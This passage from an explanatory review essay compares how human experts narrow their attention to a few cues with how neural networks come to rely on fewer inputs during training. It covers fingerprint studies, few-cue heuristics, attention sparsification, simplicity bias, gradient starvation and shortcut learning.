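| Matching fingerprints | Large gorilla in the ridges | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Robson and Tangen think the analysts missed the large gorilla because of their skill. Ridges thicken when a finger presses harder, and pressure varies from one impression to the next, so analysts learn to ignore thickness. Over all six pairs, they were right 93% of the time, against 69% for the novices, and they never declared a match between prints from different fingers. They also didn't hurry, spending an average of 108 seconds on the pair with the gorilla, twice as long as the novices.

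Age may have contributed to the difference between the groups, since the analysts were about twice as old as the novices and other studies have linked age to inattentional blindness. But age alone would also have made the analysts worse at spotting the small gorilla, and they were not. Another reason for caution is that the difference was no longer significant when Robson and Tangen counted only people who mentioned the gorilla before any follow-up questions.

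Missing a gorilla does no harm to a fingerprint match, but the experienced nurses missed signs they needed for the diagnosis, which is more worrying. Their result is weak evidence about expertise in general, because the study had only 40 nurses and "experienced" meant two or more years on a hospital ward. In radiology, the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identified only five papers on the problem, though some did use findings that a doctor would want to know about, such as a large breast mass.

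### The cost of having ignored something

Experts can miss a one-off surprise, such as a gorilla, but a more lasting problem arises when a cue they have learned to ignore starts to matter. Studies of category learning can measure this problem because researchers invent the categories and can change them partway through.

*The cost of selective attention in category learning* (Best, Yim and Sloutsky, 2013) compared adults with infants aged six to eight months. Both groups learned a new visual category while the researchers tracked their gaze. Halfway through, without warning, the researchers switched to another category, for which the previously relevant features were irrelevant and vice versa. The adults had learned to look selectively at the relevant features, and their accuracy dropped after the switch. The infants, who had not narrowed their attention, learned both categories without a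 comparable decline. *Exploration, Distributed Attention, and Development of Category Learning*, which tested adults and children aged four to six, reports that young children also often divide their attention between relevant and irrelevant features.

Among adults, the harm from narrowed attention depends on how they learned. Hoffman and Rehder (2010) taught people the same categories in two ways. Some practised naming an object's category, which requires looking at only a few informative features. Others practised predicting a missing feature, which gives a learner reason to study the whole object. When both groups later had to make a distinction they had not been trained on, those who had practised naming did worse. Eye movements suggested that this was because they had looked at fewer features during training, and so knew less about the rest, and because they were slow to redirect their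 attention to features that had become useful.

The second cause tends to perpetuate itself, because a learner who does not look at a feature gets no evidence that it has become informative. After a change, learners can tell from their mistakes that something is wrong, but not where to look instead. In *Learning-Induced Changes in Attentional Allocation during Categorization*, Blair and Homa found that people who had trained on incomplete information developed habits of attention that made them do worse than people with no training.

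### What makes a narrow judgement trustworthy?

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein are psychologists from opposing traditions. Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders. In 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting expert intuition. First, the environment must contain stable relations between recognisable cues and the outcomes that follow. Second, people must have had an adequate chance to learn those relations through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. People can feel sure of their judgement even where there is nothing reliable to learn, so confidence is not a substitute for either condition.

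In the category experiments, the first condition failed halfway through. The chess players' problem was feedback, since the smothered mate wins the game and playing it would rarely have taught anyone to look for a faster win.

Neither condition limits how many cues an expert should use. It seems natural that more would be better, but Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, found that a rule using very few cues can predict better than rules using many when data are scarce. Their main example, take-the-best, decides which of two objects has more of something, such as which of two cities has the higher rate of homelessness. It works as follows:

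1. For each cue, count how often it pointed to the right object (R) and to the wrong one (W) in the training data. Its validity is R / (R + W). If the city with more unemployment had more homelessness in eight pairs out of ten, the validity of unemployment is 0.8.
2. Rank the cues by validity.
3. For a new pair, check the top cue. If the objects differ on it, decide on that basis and ignore everything else. If they do not, go to the next cue.

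When the cues are measured on a continuous scale, two objects almost always differ on the first cue, so the rule usually relies on that cue alone.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested take-the-best on 19 real datasets, training on as few as two objects and predicting the rest, with 5,000 repetitions. With three to ten training objects, it was more accurate than every rival, including linear regression, which weighs all the cues. With seven objects it reached 74%, close to the 76% it achieved after training on half of each dataset. Larger samples remove the advantage. In an earlier comparison that trained on half the data, regression and take-the-best were both 76% accurate. In another study, take-the-best matched or beat its competitors, including a small neural network, only when trained on at most 40% of the objects.

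The usual explanation divides a rule's average squared error into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error from leaving out something real, variance is the error from estimating the rule on one small sample instead of another, and noise is whatever no rule could predict. Suppose a minor cue has a true weight of 0.2, the noise has a variance of 1, and the cues are standardised and unrelated to each other. Leaving the minor cue out adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the error, however much data there is, while estimating its weight from n examples adds roughly 1/n. The two are equal at about 25 examples, so ignoring the cue is better with 10 examples, when estimating its weight would add 0.10, and using it is better with 100, when estimating its weight would add 0.01.

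Katsikopoulos and colleagues suspect that this accounts for much of take-the-best's success, but they say a full explanation is still lacking. Small samples usually failed to rank even the best cues correctly, but this hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy depended much more on getting each cue's direction right, meaning whether a higher cue value goes with a higher or lower outcome. Even two training objects gave the right direction about 60% of the time, and ten gave it about 80%.

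People's beliefs can also supply the cue directions. The researchers asked 50 students in Berlin about the direction of 51 cues in ten of the datasets, then ran take-the-best on the majority's answers. The rule was equally narrow in all ten datasets, but its accuracy varied. In seven datasets where the directions were fairly intuitive, it was right 68% of the time, as good as when it had trained on half the data. In the other three it was right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For instance, students expected lower speed limits to mean fewer accidents, but in the data the stretches of road with lower limits had more.

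These tests drew the training and test objects from the same dataset, so they show that few-cue rules hold up with small samples but don't show whether they hold up when the cues change meaning. If a cue has a validity of 0.8 and its relation to the outcome reverses, a rule that uses only that cue goes from 80% right to 20%, while a rule that also weighs other, unchanged cues will usually lose less. An expert's narrow attention therefore counts as skill only where the relation the expert learned still holds. Fingerprint analysts can safely ignore ridge thickness as long as it reflects pressure and not identity, just as the students who checked letter strings could safely skip letters until the researchers moved the errors.

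## Does a neural network's evidence narrow as it trains?

Researchers can track which evidence a network uses more closely than they can for a person, because they can compute attributions for every copy of the network they save during training. In most of the networks they have studied this way, the output comes to depend on fewer pixels, words or other raw inputs. Some networks are exceptions, and narrowing occurs in both sound and unsound learning.

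### Attribution entropy over training

The most direct measurement is in *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions During Training of Neural Networks* (2025), which Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2023. They trained networks on two standard collections of small images, FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), and then did the following:

1. They computed attributions over the course of training for a set of images, some of which the network had trained on and some of which it had not. They used both layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM.
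2. They summarised the attributions by their overall size and their entropy.
3. They checked how closely these two numbers rose or fell together with the network's performance.

With layer-wise relevance propagation, the attributions grew during training and their entropy fell on both datasets. The growth is expected, because this method divides the network's output score among the inputs, and training tends to raise the score of the right class. Growth alone would not lower the entropy, which depends on each attribution's share of the total, because doubling every attribution leaves the shares unchanged.

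Entropy fell during training on both FashionMNIST, which gave a good fit, and CIFAR-10, which led to slight overfitting. Terzieva and colleagues conclude that the trend does not depend on how well a network generalises. If so, a developer could not tell from falling entropy alone whether a network generalises well.

However, the study covers only two datasets, one with a good fit and one with slight overfitting, so it cannot fully separate the effect of overfitting from other differences between the datasets. Overfitting is also a different failure from adopting a shortcut. The researchers did not plant a spurious cue or test the networks out of distribution, so their result only suggests that entropy would also fall in a network that learned a shortcut.

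The correlations between the attribution summaries and performance differed depending on whether the network was overfitting. But that may only mean that performance on new images stopped improving while entropy kept falling. A developer could see that plateau from the performance curve alone. The Grad-CAM values were too volatile to give significant results, so whether a trend was visible depended on the attribution method.

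### Counting cues that people can name

In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) counted the cues a network used instead of measuring entropy. They listed cues for each task and tested, throughout training, whether the network's output still varied with each cue among images with the same label. For example, if the output for harmless moles changes with the patient's age, the network is using something related to age. They ran three statistical tests for each cue and used the majority result.

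| Task | Cues listed | Share used at first | Share used later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task in which two inputs matter | 100 | 26% | 2% |
| Telling a handwritten 3 from an 8 | 20 | most | less than half |
| Detecting melanoma, network pre-trained on other photographs | 12 | 25% | about 60% |
| Detecting melanoma, network trained from scratch | 12 | about 0% | about 60% |

In the artificial task, the network reduced the number of inputs it used in steps. It first went from 26 inputs to three, the two that mattered and one that did not. It then spent about 20 epochs doing no better than a simple linear classifier, which was right 87% of the time. After that, its accuracy rose again, and after epoch 45 it used only the two inputs that mattered, so in this case narrowing accompanied real improvement.

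The melanoma networks did the opposite. Penzel and colleagues point out that the listed cues in this task, such as a mole's asymmetry or the structures visible inside it, are complex, so a network has to learn to extract them before it can use them. The evidence a network uses can therefore narrow and broaden at once. As the network learns to trace a mole's border, its output may depend on fewer pixels but on one more cue that a doctor would recognise.

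Using more kinds of evidence did not guarantee sound learning either. Both melanoma networks came to use all four cues the researchers had listed as known biases: the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and colourful patches in some images. A developer who watched only for narrowing would have missed this.

These tests can show that an output statistically depends on a cue, but not that the cue causes the output. Both networks seemed to use each image's archive ID number, which isn't in the image. The numbers run consecutively, so they probably correlate with which collection an image came from, and the networks may have picked up some visible difference between the collections.

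### A classifier that narrows onto small primes

Narrowing is easiest to judge when people already know where the useful evidence is. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) give an example from number theory in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1. Its rank describes how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many, while a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many that all build on a single basic solution.

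Mathematicians learn about the rank by counting solutions in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime p. They define

aₚ = p + 1 − (number of solutions)

where the count includes one extra solution "at infinity". For the equation above and p = 5, there are 9 solutions, so a₅ = 5 + 1 − 9 = −3. Dividing by 2√p puts the value between −1 and 1, here about −0.67.

The network received 1,229 of these values for each curve, one for every prime below 10,000, and had to tell rank 0 from rank 1. It trained on 13,872 curves and classified 99.88% of another 3,468 correctly. At each epoch, the researchers computed a saliency map, which here is the average slope of a class score with respect to each value. After the first epoch the map looked like noise. By the fourth it was smooth, with waves below about p = 4,000, and by the seventh it was sharply concentrated on the small primes.

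The network narrowed its evidence to real structure in the data. The average of aₚ over many curves of the same rank rises and falls with p in a pattern called a murmuration, and in this dataset the averages for rank 0 and rank 1 differ most at small primes. A second network, a transformer given only the first 100 primes (up to 541), still reached 99.51%, so small primes contain nearly all the information the task needs.

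Howard and colleagues note that the map shows the network gave most weight to the region where the known signal is strongest, but not that it discovered murmurations independently. The map also averages slopes that can be positive or negative, so a prime that pushes some curves towards rank 1 and others away from it could seem unimportant. The test curves had the same range of conductors (a measure of a curve's complexity) as the training curves, so the result does not show how well the evidence would carry over to more complex curves.

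### Why attention settles on a few tokens

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention layer gives each token t a raw value sₜ, and a function called softmax turns these values into shares:

shareₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed mathematically why training tends to concentrate these shares. The paper gives each token a score, γ, that measures how strongly the token pushes the output towards the training label.

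Two tokens are enough to show the mechanism. Let g be the difference between their raw values, so that the first token's share is α = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). The output's push towards the label is αγ₁ + (1 − α)γ₂, and its slope with respect to g is

α(1 − α)(γ₁ − γ₂)

If the first token has the higher score, this slope is positive for every finite g. A gradient step can therefore always improve the fit by widening the gap, and attention moves further towards the first token:

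| Gap g | Share of the first token | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.04 |

The share would reach 1 only if the gap became infinite. The slope also shrinks as α approaches 1, so sharpening slows, and in practice training ends before attention fully concentrates.

With more tokens and more training examples, a single set of attention weights has to pick out the right token in every input. This is possible if the tokens are separable, meaning that some weight vector gives the chosen token in each input a higher raw value than all the others. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that puts each chosen token at least 1 above the other tokens in its input. Depending on where training starts,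 attention can settle on a token that is better than its close competitors but not the best in the input.

The main proofs cover a single attention layer with the rest of the network held fixed, so they do not describe a full language model. They do show that the pressure to sharpen does not depend on whether a token is a core cue. The score depends only on the training label, so attention can concentrate on a word that happens to accompany the label in every training text, just as it can on a meaningful word. Which cue it concentrates on depends on other features of training, including how easy each cue is to learn.

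### When attention sharpens

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied the timing of this process. In their simplest task, a network sees a sequence of tokens, but only the last one determines the answer. Attention starts out uniform, so in a sequence of 512 tokens the last one gets 0.2% of it. The network has to learn both where to look and what to do with the token there, and neither is much use without the other.

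The loss therefore hardly falls at first. During this plateau, the weights that process the relevant token improve slowly, and attention starts to shift to that token only afterwards. More attention to the token gives the weights a clearer signal, and as the weights improve, attending to the token reduces the loss more, so the loss suddenly drops. In the simplified model, the plateau's length was roughly proportional to the sequence length and to the square root of the number of values that describe each token. If the relevant token appeared n times in the sequence, the plateau was about n times shorter.

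The researchers found a similar effect of repetition in a more realistic recall task. The network saw pairs of symbols followed by one symbol from an earlier pair, and had to supply its partner. Repeating the relevant pair within a sequence made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, and using some symbols more often across the training data made it emerge up to twice as soon. But the repetition that made sharp attention form sooner also made shortcuts available, and too much of it led networks to strategies that failed on sequences without repetition. For example, when the queried symbol appears two or more times, a network can answer with whichever partner symbol is most frequent in the sequence, without looking up the pair.

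Sharp attention contributes to real abilities in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, and compared ten runs at each of five sizes. A typical task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. When a model learned such a task, several of its attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights within a layer) changed from nearly uniform attention to a sharp pattern between one checkpoint and the next.

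The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, which recovered most of the missing performance. They had picked the heads with the largest effect on the same example, which inflates the result, but the experiment still shows that the new patterns helped produce the ability. Runs of the same size learned the repetition task at widely different points, depending on their random starting weights, and some of the smaller models never learned it. An alarm that relied on sound narrowing occurring at a fixed point in training would therefore misclassify many runs.

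### Heads that narrow together and then spread out

The heads in a network do not all sharpen onto the same evidence. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained small networks to predict a token from the 12 before it. These 12 positions formed three groups of four, with the first group influencing the answer most and the third least. The networks had three heads and learned in stages:

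1. Attention began uniform, and then all three heads concentrated on the most influential group.
2. One head moved to the second group while the other two stayed on the first.
3. Another head moved to the third group, so that each head covered a different one.

Each head ended up attending to about four positions, but the heads together covered four positions at first, then eight and finally twelve. The network's combined evidence narrowed sharply and then widened on the way to the correct solution. The average entropy per head would not show the widening, and if the combined attention were measured at the first stage, the network would appear to have settled on a third of the evidence it needed.

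Networks trained on less data completed fewer stages of this process. With 600 training samples, the network still gave little weight to the third group after it had begun to overfit. Its evidence was too narrow, even though it used only core cues.

Averages over a large model can hide changes in individual attention heads. *S³* (2026) measured attention entropy on fixed passages of text in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The whole decline occurred in roughly the first 2% of training steps. Individual heads can keep changing for longer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked how much of one head's attention went to a key token in a model with 160 million parameters. The share was 5% at step 512, 1% at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000, 69% at step 5,000 and 93% at the end of training. In a larger model, the equivalent head's share reached 72% and then fell to 34%.

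### How few pixels are enough?

A fully trained network can make confident predictions from very little of an image. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) started with a whole image and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, they kept the last 5% of pixels, about 51 of 1,024. The table gives results for ResNet18, one of their architectures.

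| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

The selected pixels look like scattered dots. Four people classified such images correctly 19% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, a standard network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident in its original prediction. Many of those pixels lay near the borders of the image. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. A new network trained and tested on only 10% of each image's pixels reached 71% accuracy, compared with 77% for the standard network on full images.

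Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation: a network treats patterns that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a class. They argue that the patterns are real regularities in the datasets, because new networks trained on them can classify new images. An ordinary test would not expose the problem, as with other shortcuts.

The finding is limited evidence of narrowing, because a network may use more pixels than it needs for a prediction. If a network has five cues and any one of them is enough for a confident answer, the smallest sufficient set contains one cue, even though attribution on the full image may be spread evenly over all five. The first network's prediction also determined which pixels were kept, so a second network trained on those pixels could infer the prediction from their arrangement. When given only the pixels selected for one ResNet18, that network classified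 95% of images correctly, but another ResNet18 that had trained on full images classified only 26% correctly.

Within each network, narrow evidence was associated with error, as the sufficient sets were smaller for images the network got wrong than for those it got right. This is surprising because the networks were less confident about the images they got wrong, and lower confidence should mean that more pixels are needed to reach a given threshold. The pattern also held on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with blur, noise and other corruptions. However, these comparisons are between images within a finished network, so they do not show that a network whose evidence narrows more during training will make more mistakes.

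Averaging the outputs of several networks increased the size of the sufficient sets and also raised accuracy. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing increased the size of the sets too. For ResNet18, hiding pixels this way lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

### Why adversarial training produces sparse maps

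Adversarial training can make a network's evidence look more concentrated without teaching it a new task. For each training image, the computer finds the slight alteration that most raises the loss, and the network trains on the altered image. Usually no pixel may change by more than a small amount, ε. Researchers had noticed that the resulting networks have sparse saliency maps that follow the outlines of objects, while maps of ordinary networks look noisy. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the sparsity.

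It is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score is the sum of each pixel value xᵢ times a slope wᵢ. The most damaging alteration moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

To make a classifier resist such attacks, training has to keep the sum of its absolute slopes small. Suppose one pixel differs by 1 between two classes and another by 0.5, and the classifier's output must differ by 1 between them. It could use only the first pixel, with slopes of 1 and 0, or both, with slopes of 0.8 and 0.4. The absolute slopes add up to 1 with one pixel and 1.2 with both, so adversarial training favours dropping the weaker pixel.

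A penalty on the Euclidean length of the slope vector would favour using both pixels, since the length is 0.89 with both and 1 with only one. Consistent with this, the maps did not become sparser when Lunk and colleagues limited the Euclidean size of the alteration instead of the change to each pixel. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, did not make them sparser either.

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit where the data and number of neurons grow without bound and the budget shrinks toward zero. Experiments with much deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were consistent with it. Even small budgets, which left accuracy about the same as in ordinary training, made the maps sparser. Two networks can therefore be about equally accurate on ordinary images but differ in how concentrated their maps are because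 they were trained differently.

The penalty favours any pixels that strongly separate the classes, including those in a high-contrast spurious cue, so sparse maps that follow outlines are not necessarily more trustworthy, though they may look it. Carter and colleagues also found evidence that an adversarially trained network overinterpreted its inputs.

A network's evidence can narrow even while its performance declines within a single training run. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) tracked cues that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. The network used these shared cues most around epoch 110, then relied on fewer of them as it began to overfit.

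### Other training choices that change concentration

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared language models trained on sequences of different lengths and found that training on longer sequences made attention more concentrated, whatever the length of the test text. The order of the training data has a smaller effect. In *Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?* (2025), presenting easy material first raised attention entropy by only about 2%, though more than 95% of the heads changed in the same direction.

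Later training can also move attribution from one part of the input to another, a change known as explanation drift. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traced failures of a language model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, through the stages that follow its initial training. Attribution shifted most between parts of the prompt while the model trained on example answers, and much less during later reinforcement learning.

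*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested whether concentrating a network's attention is enough to improve its skill. Language models trained first on abstract, rule-generated data learned better afterward and had a few sharply focused attention heads, which carried the benefit. Using a penalty to make attention equally sharp did not produce the same improvement, so what the heads had learned to attend to mattered more than how sharply they focused.

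Broad attention can be just as valuable. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) reports that disabling the heads with the broadest attention, measured by entropy, damaged a language model more than disabling the most focused heads or random ones, especially on reasoning tasks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) cites work by Zhai and colleagues, who found that training becomes unstable when attention entropy collapses, meaning that attention becomes excessively concentrated.

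It is hard to set a fixed threshold for a suspicious level of concentration. For example, a model trained on long texts may have lower attention entropy than one trained on short texts even if neither uses a shortcut. A fair comparison therefore needs runs with the same architecture, data and training method.

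## Why does training favour the easiest cue?

Training concentrates a network's evidence on cues that help it fit the labels. When several cues would work, the network usually settles on the one that is easiest to learn, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. They first proposed it to explain why large networks usually do well on new examples, even though they have enough weights to memorise random labels. The networks may do well because training finds simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same tendency can make a network ignore nearly all the useful evidence in its training data.

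### One simple cue beside 249 complex ones

Shah and colleagues measured a cue's simplicity by the number of thresholds a rule needs to get the best possible accuracy from it, with fewer thresholds meaning a simpler cue. To make these thresholds countable, they used lists of numbers as inputs, with each number acting as a separate cue. For a linear cue, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other has values between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold at zero separates them. For a "slab" cue, the classes alternate in bands along the number line, so five bands require four thresholds and seven bands require six.

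In the main datasets every cue predicted the label perfectly on its own. A network could have used one cue or combined them all, and combining them would have been safer, because a disturbance to one cue would then hardly matter. To find out which cues a trained network relied on, the researchers used an intervention test:

1. They replaced the simple cue in each test example with its value from another example picked at random. This kept the cue's values realistic but broke their link with the label.
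2. They restored the simple cue and scrambled all the complex ones in the same way.
3. Each time, they measured how well the network's outputs still separated the classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Scrambling the simple cue lowered the score to 0.5, while scrambling all the complex cues left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's confidence. The result was the same when 249 five-band cues accompanied a single linear one. The networks could use the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the linear cue was removed. Simplicity was also relative, as networks relied on a five-band cue, the kind they had ignored beside a linear cue, when the other cues had seven bands.

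The researchers repeated the test with pictures. Each image had a handwritten MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, and zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified these pairs perfectly using only the digit, and scrambling the photographs had no effect. One of the four, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

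Relying on the simpler of two perfect cues does not reduce accuracy until conditions change. But Shah and colleagues also made the linear cue uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, while the seven-band cues remained perfect. The networks still relied on the linear cue and got about 95% of ordinary test examples right, when they could have got 100%. Tuning learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training made the networks use the complex cues in these datasets.

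These experiments don't divide cues into core and spurious, because every cue stayed linked to the label until the researchers scrambled it. Shah and colleagues present the idea that spurious cues tend to be the simple ones as a separate hypothesis. It is plausible for a grassy background, but a core cue can be simple too.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the theory to a broader family of datasets. They proved that, under certain conditions, a very wide network with one hidden layer ends up using only the linear cue, however many complex cues accompany it. They also defined the bias without requiring a list of cues. A network has it if its output depends on only a few directions in input space, even though a second network could classify the data well from what remains. The second condition distinguishes this narrowing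 from information reduction in people, who drop information that the task does not require. Because a single direction can combine thousands of pixels, a network that is very narrow in this sense may still have an attribution map that spreads across the whole image.

### Two cues of unequal strength

A small model shows how a modest advantage can become almost total. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each example have two cues, x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. Both predict the label perfectly, but x₁ has strength 3 and x₂ has strength 1. The network's output is

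f = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂

The squares mimic a two-layer network, which multiplies a signal by two weights in turn. Here the two weights are equal, and both cues start with the same small weight, u₀.

The margin, m = y × f, is large when the output firmly favours the right label. For two classes, the usual loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−m)). Its slope gives an error signal, g = 1 / (1 + exp(m)), which measures how hard an example still pushes on the weights. If the gradient steps are very small, the weight for a cue of strength sᵢ grows at the rate

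duᵢ/dt = 2g × sᵢ × uᵢ

The weight itself appears on the right, so it grows like money at compound interest, and the stronger cue earns three times the rate. Let G be the error signal accumulated since the start of training. Solving the equation gives uᵢ = u₀ exp(2sᵢG), so each cue contributes sᵢu₀² exp(4sᵢG) to the margin. The ratio of the two contributions is

3u₀² exp(12G) / (u₀² exp(4G)) = 3 exp(8G)

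The table follows the model from a starting weight of 0.1.

| Accumulated error signal G | Strong cue's contribution | Weak cue's contribution | Ratio | Current error signal g | Effective number of cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 7 | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.027 | 22 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 0.41 | 3.95 | 0.051 | 78 | 0.018 | 1.1 |

The ratio between the cues' contributions keeps climbing in the two-layer model because the growth of each weight depends on its current size. A difference in cue strength alone would not cause this. In a linear model with one weight per cue, starting from zero, each weight equals sᵢG, so the contributions are 9G and G and their ratio stays at 9 to 1 throughout training.

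The derivation does not depend on which cue is the core one. If a cow's outline is the strong cue and grass is the weak one, the model learns a genuine skill, but if grass is the stronger cue, it adopts a shortcut. Every number in the table is the same in both cases, and so is the speed at which the effective number of cues falls.

### How the stronger cue starves the weaker one

The table also shows that the error signal runs out before the network learns much of the weak cue. Under the logistic loss, the signal is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and only 0.018 at a margin of 4. The weak cue alone would bring the margin to 4 once G reached about 1.5, but with the strong cue present, the margin reaches 4 when G is only 0.41. The weak cue's contribution grows in proportion to the cube root of the strong cue's. Doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10 would require the strong cue's contribution to rise eightfold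 to about 32, where the error signal is around 10⁻¹⁴, so in practice the network has stopped learning the weak cue.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It described how cues that appear in many examples use up the gradient needed to learn rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the effect more generally, saying that one cue starves another if making the first stronger lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens when two cues of unequal strength overlap in the same examples. Their proof covers networks so wide that the output changes almost linearly with the weights.

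A small change in the data can trigger starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, which normally requires a curved boundary that uses both horizontal and vertical position. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used horizontal position alone, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

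The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps margins small, so some error signal remains for the weaker cues. In a test on coloured digits, the colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%, not far below the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned the colour, but it was less confident about it and also learned the digit's shape. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the same approach raised accuracy at recognising the hair colour of blond men, who made up under 1% of the training images, from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

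The coloured digits are weaker evidence of simplicity bias than they seem. A quarter of the images are mislabelled, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, and colour was the better predictor in training. Any learner that followed the statistics would have preferred colour, even if it were no simpler than shape. The researchers also tuned their method using the test images, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut could not do.

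Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation can protect a network from overfitting when the dominant cue also works on new data, because the network never learns the weaker, noisier cues. They illustrate how it can do harm with a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training doesn't push it to learn chess from the positions, although the book contains all the information needed to do so.

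### Availability against predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) independently varied two properties of a cue to separate a network's bias towards certain cues from the statistics of its data. Predictivity is how often the cue alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input, for instance because it is large or can be read without undoing a complicated transformation.

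Their inputs combined a core cue with a predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut cue that was equally or less predictive but more available. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, which may itself make some use of the less predictive cue. They defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut cue beyond that of the best classifier.

When the cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it than on the core cue, even though it was less predictive. In one set of experiments, where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was 64 times as large as the core cue, deeper networks showed a larger bias towards the shortcut. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear neurons produced it.

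The plain linear model above favoured the stronger cue by 9 to 1 because both cues were perfect, so many linear rules fitted the data and the strengths of the cues determined which rule training reached. When both cues sometimes fail, there is a single best linear rule, and a linear model approaches it after enough training, whatever the size of each cue.

Hermann and colleagues derived how the two properties trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Let a be a cue's size and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations, which determines its predictivity. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core cue when

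a(shortcut) × μ(shortcut) > a(core) × μ(core)

A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 corresponds to 1.04. Training therefore favours the less predictive cue once it is about 24% larger than the other. This shows the direction of the bias but not its practical size, because the difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

The same preference appeared in images. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class, a standard network, ResNet-18, favoured the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape was less predictive. The researchers also used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for the best classifier. Removing patches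 of the background, removing its colour or enlarging the bird raised accuracy again. These results support the idea that networks often use backgrounds because backgrounds are large.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

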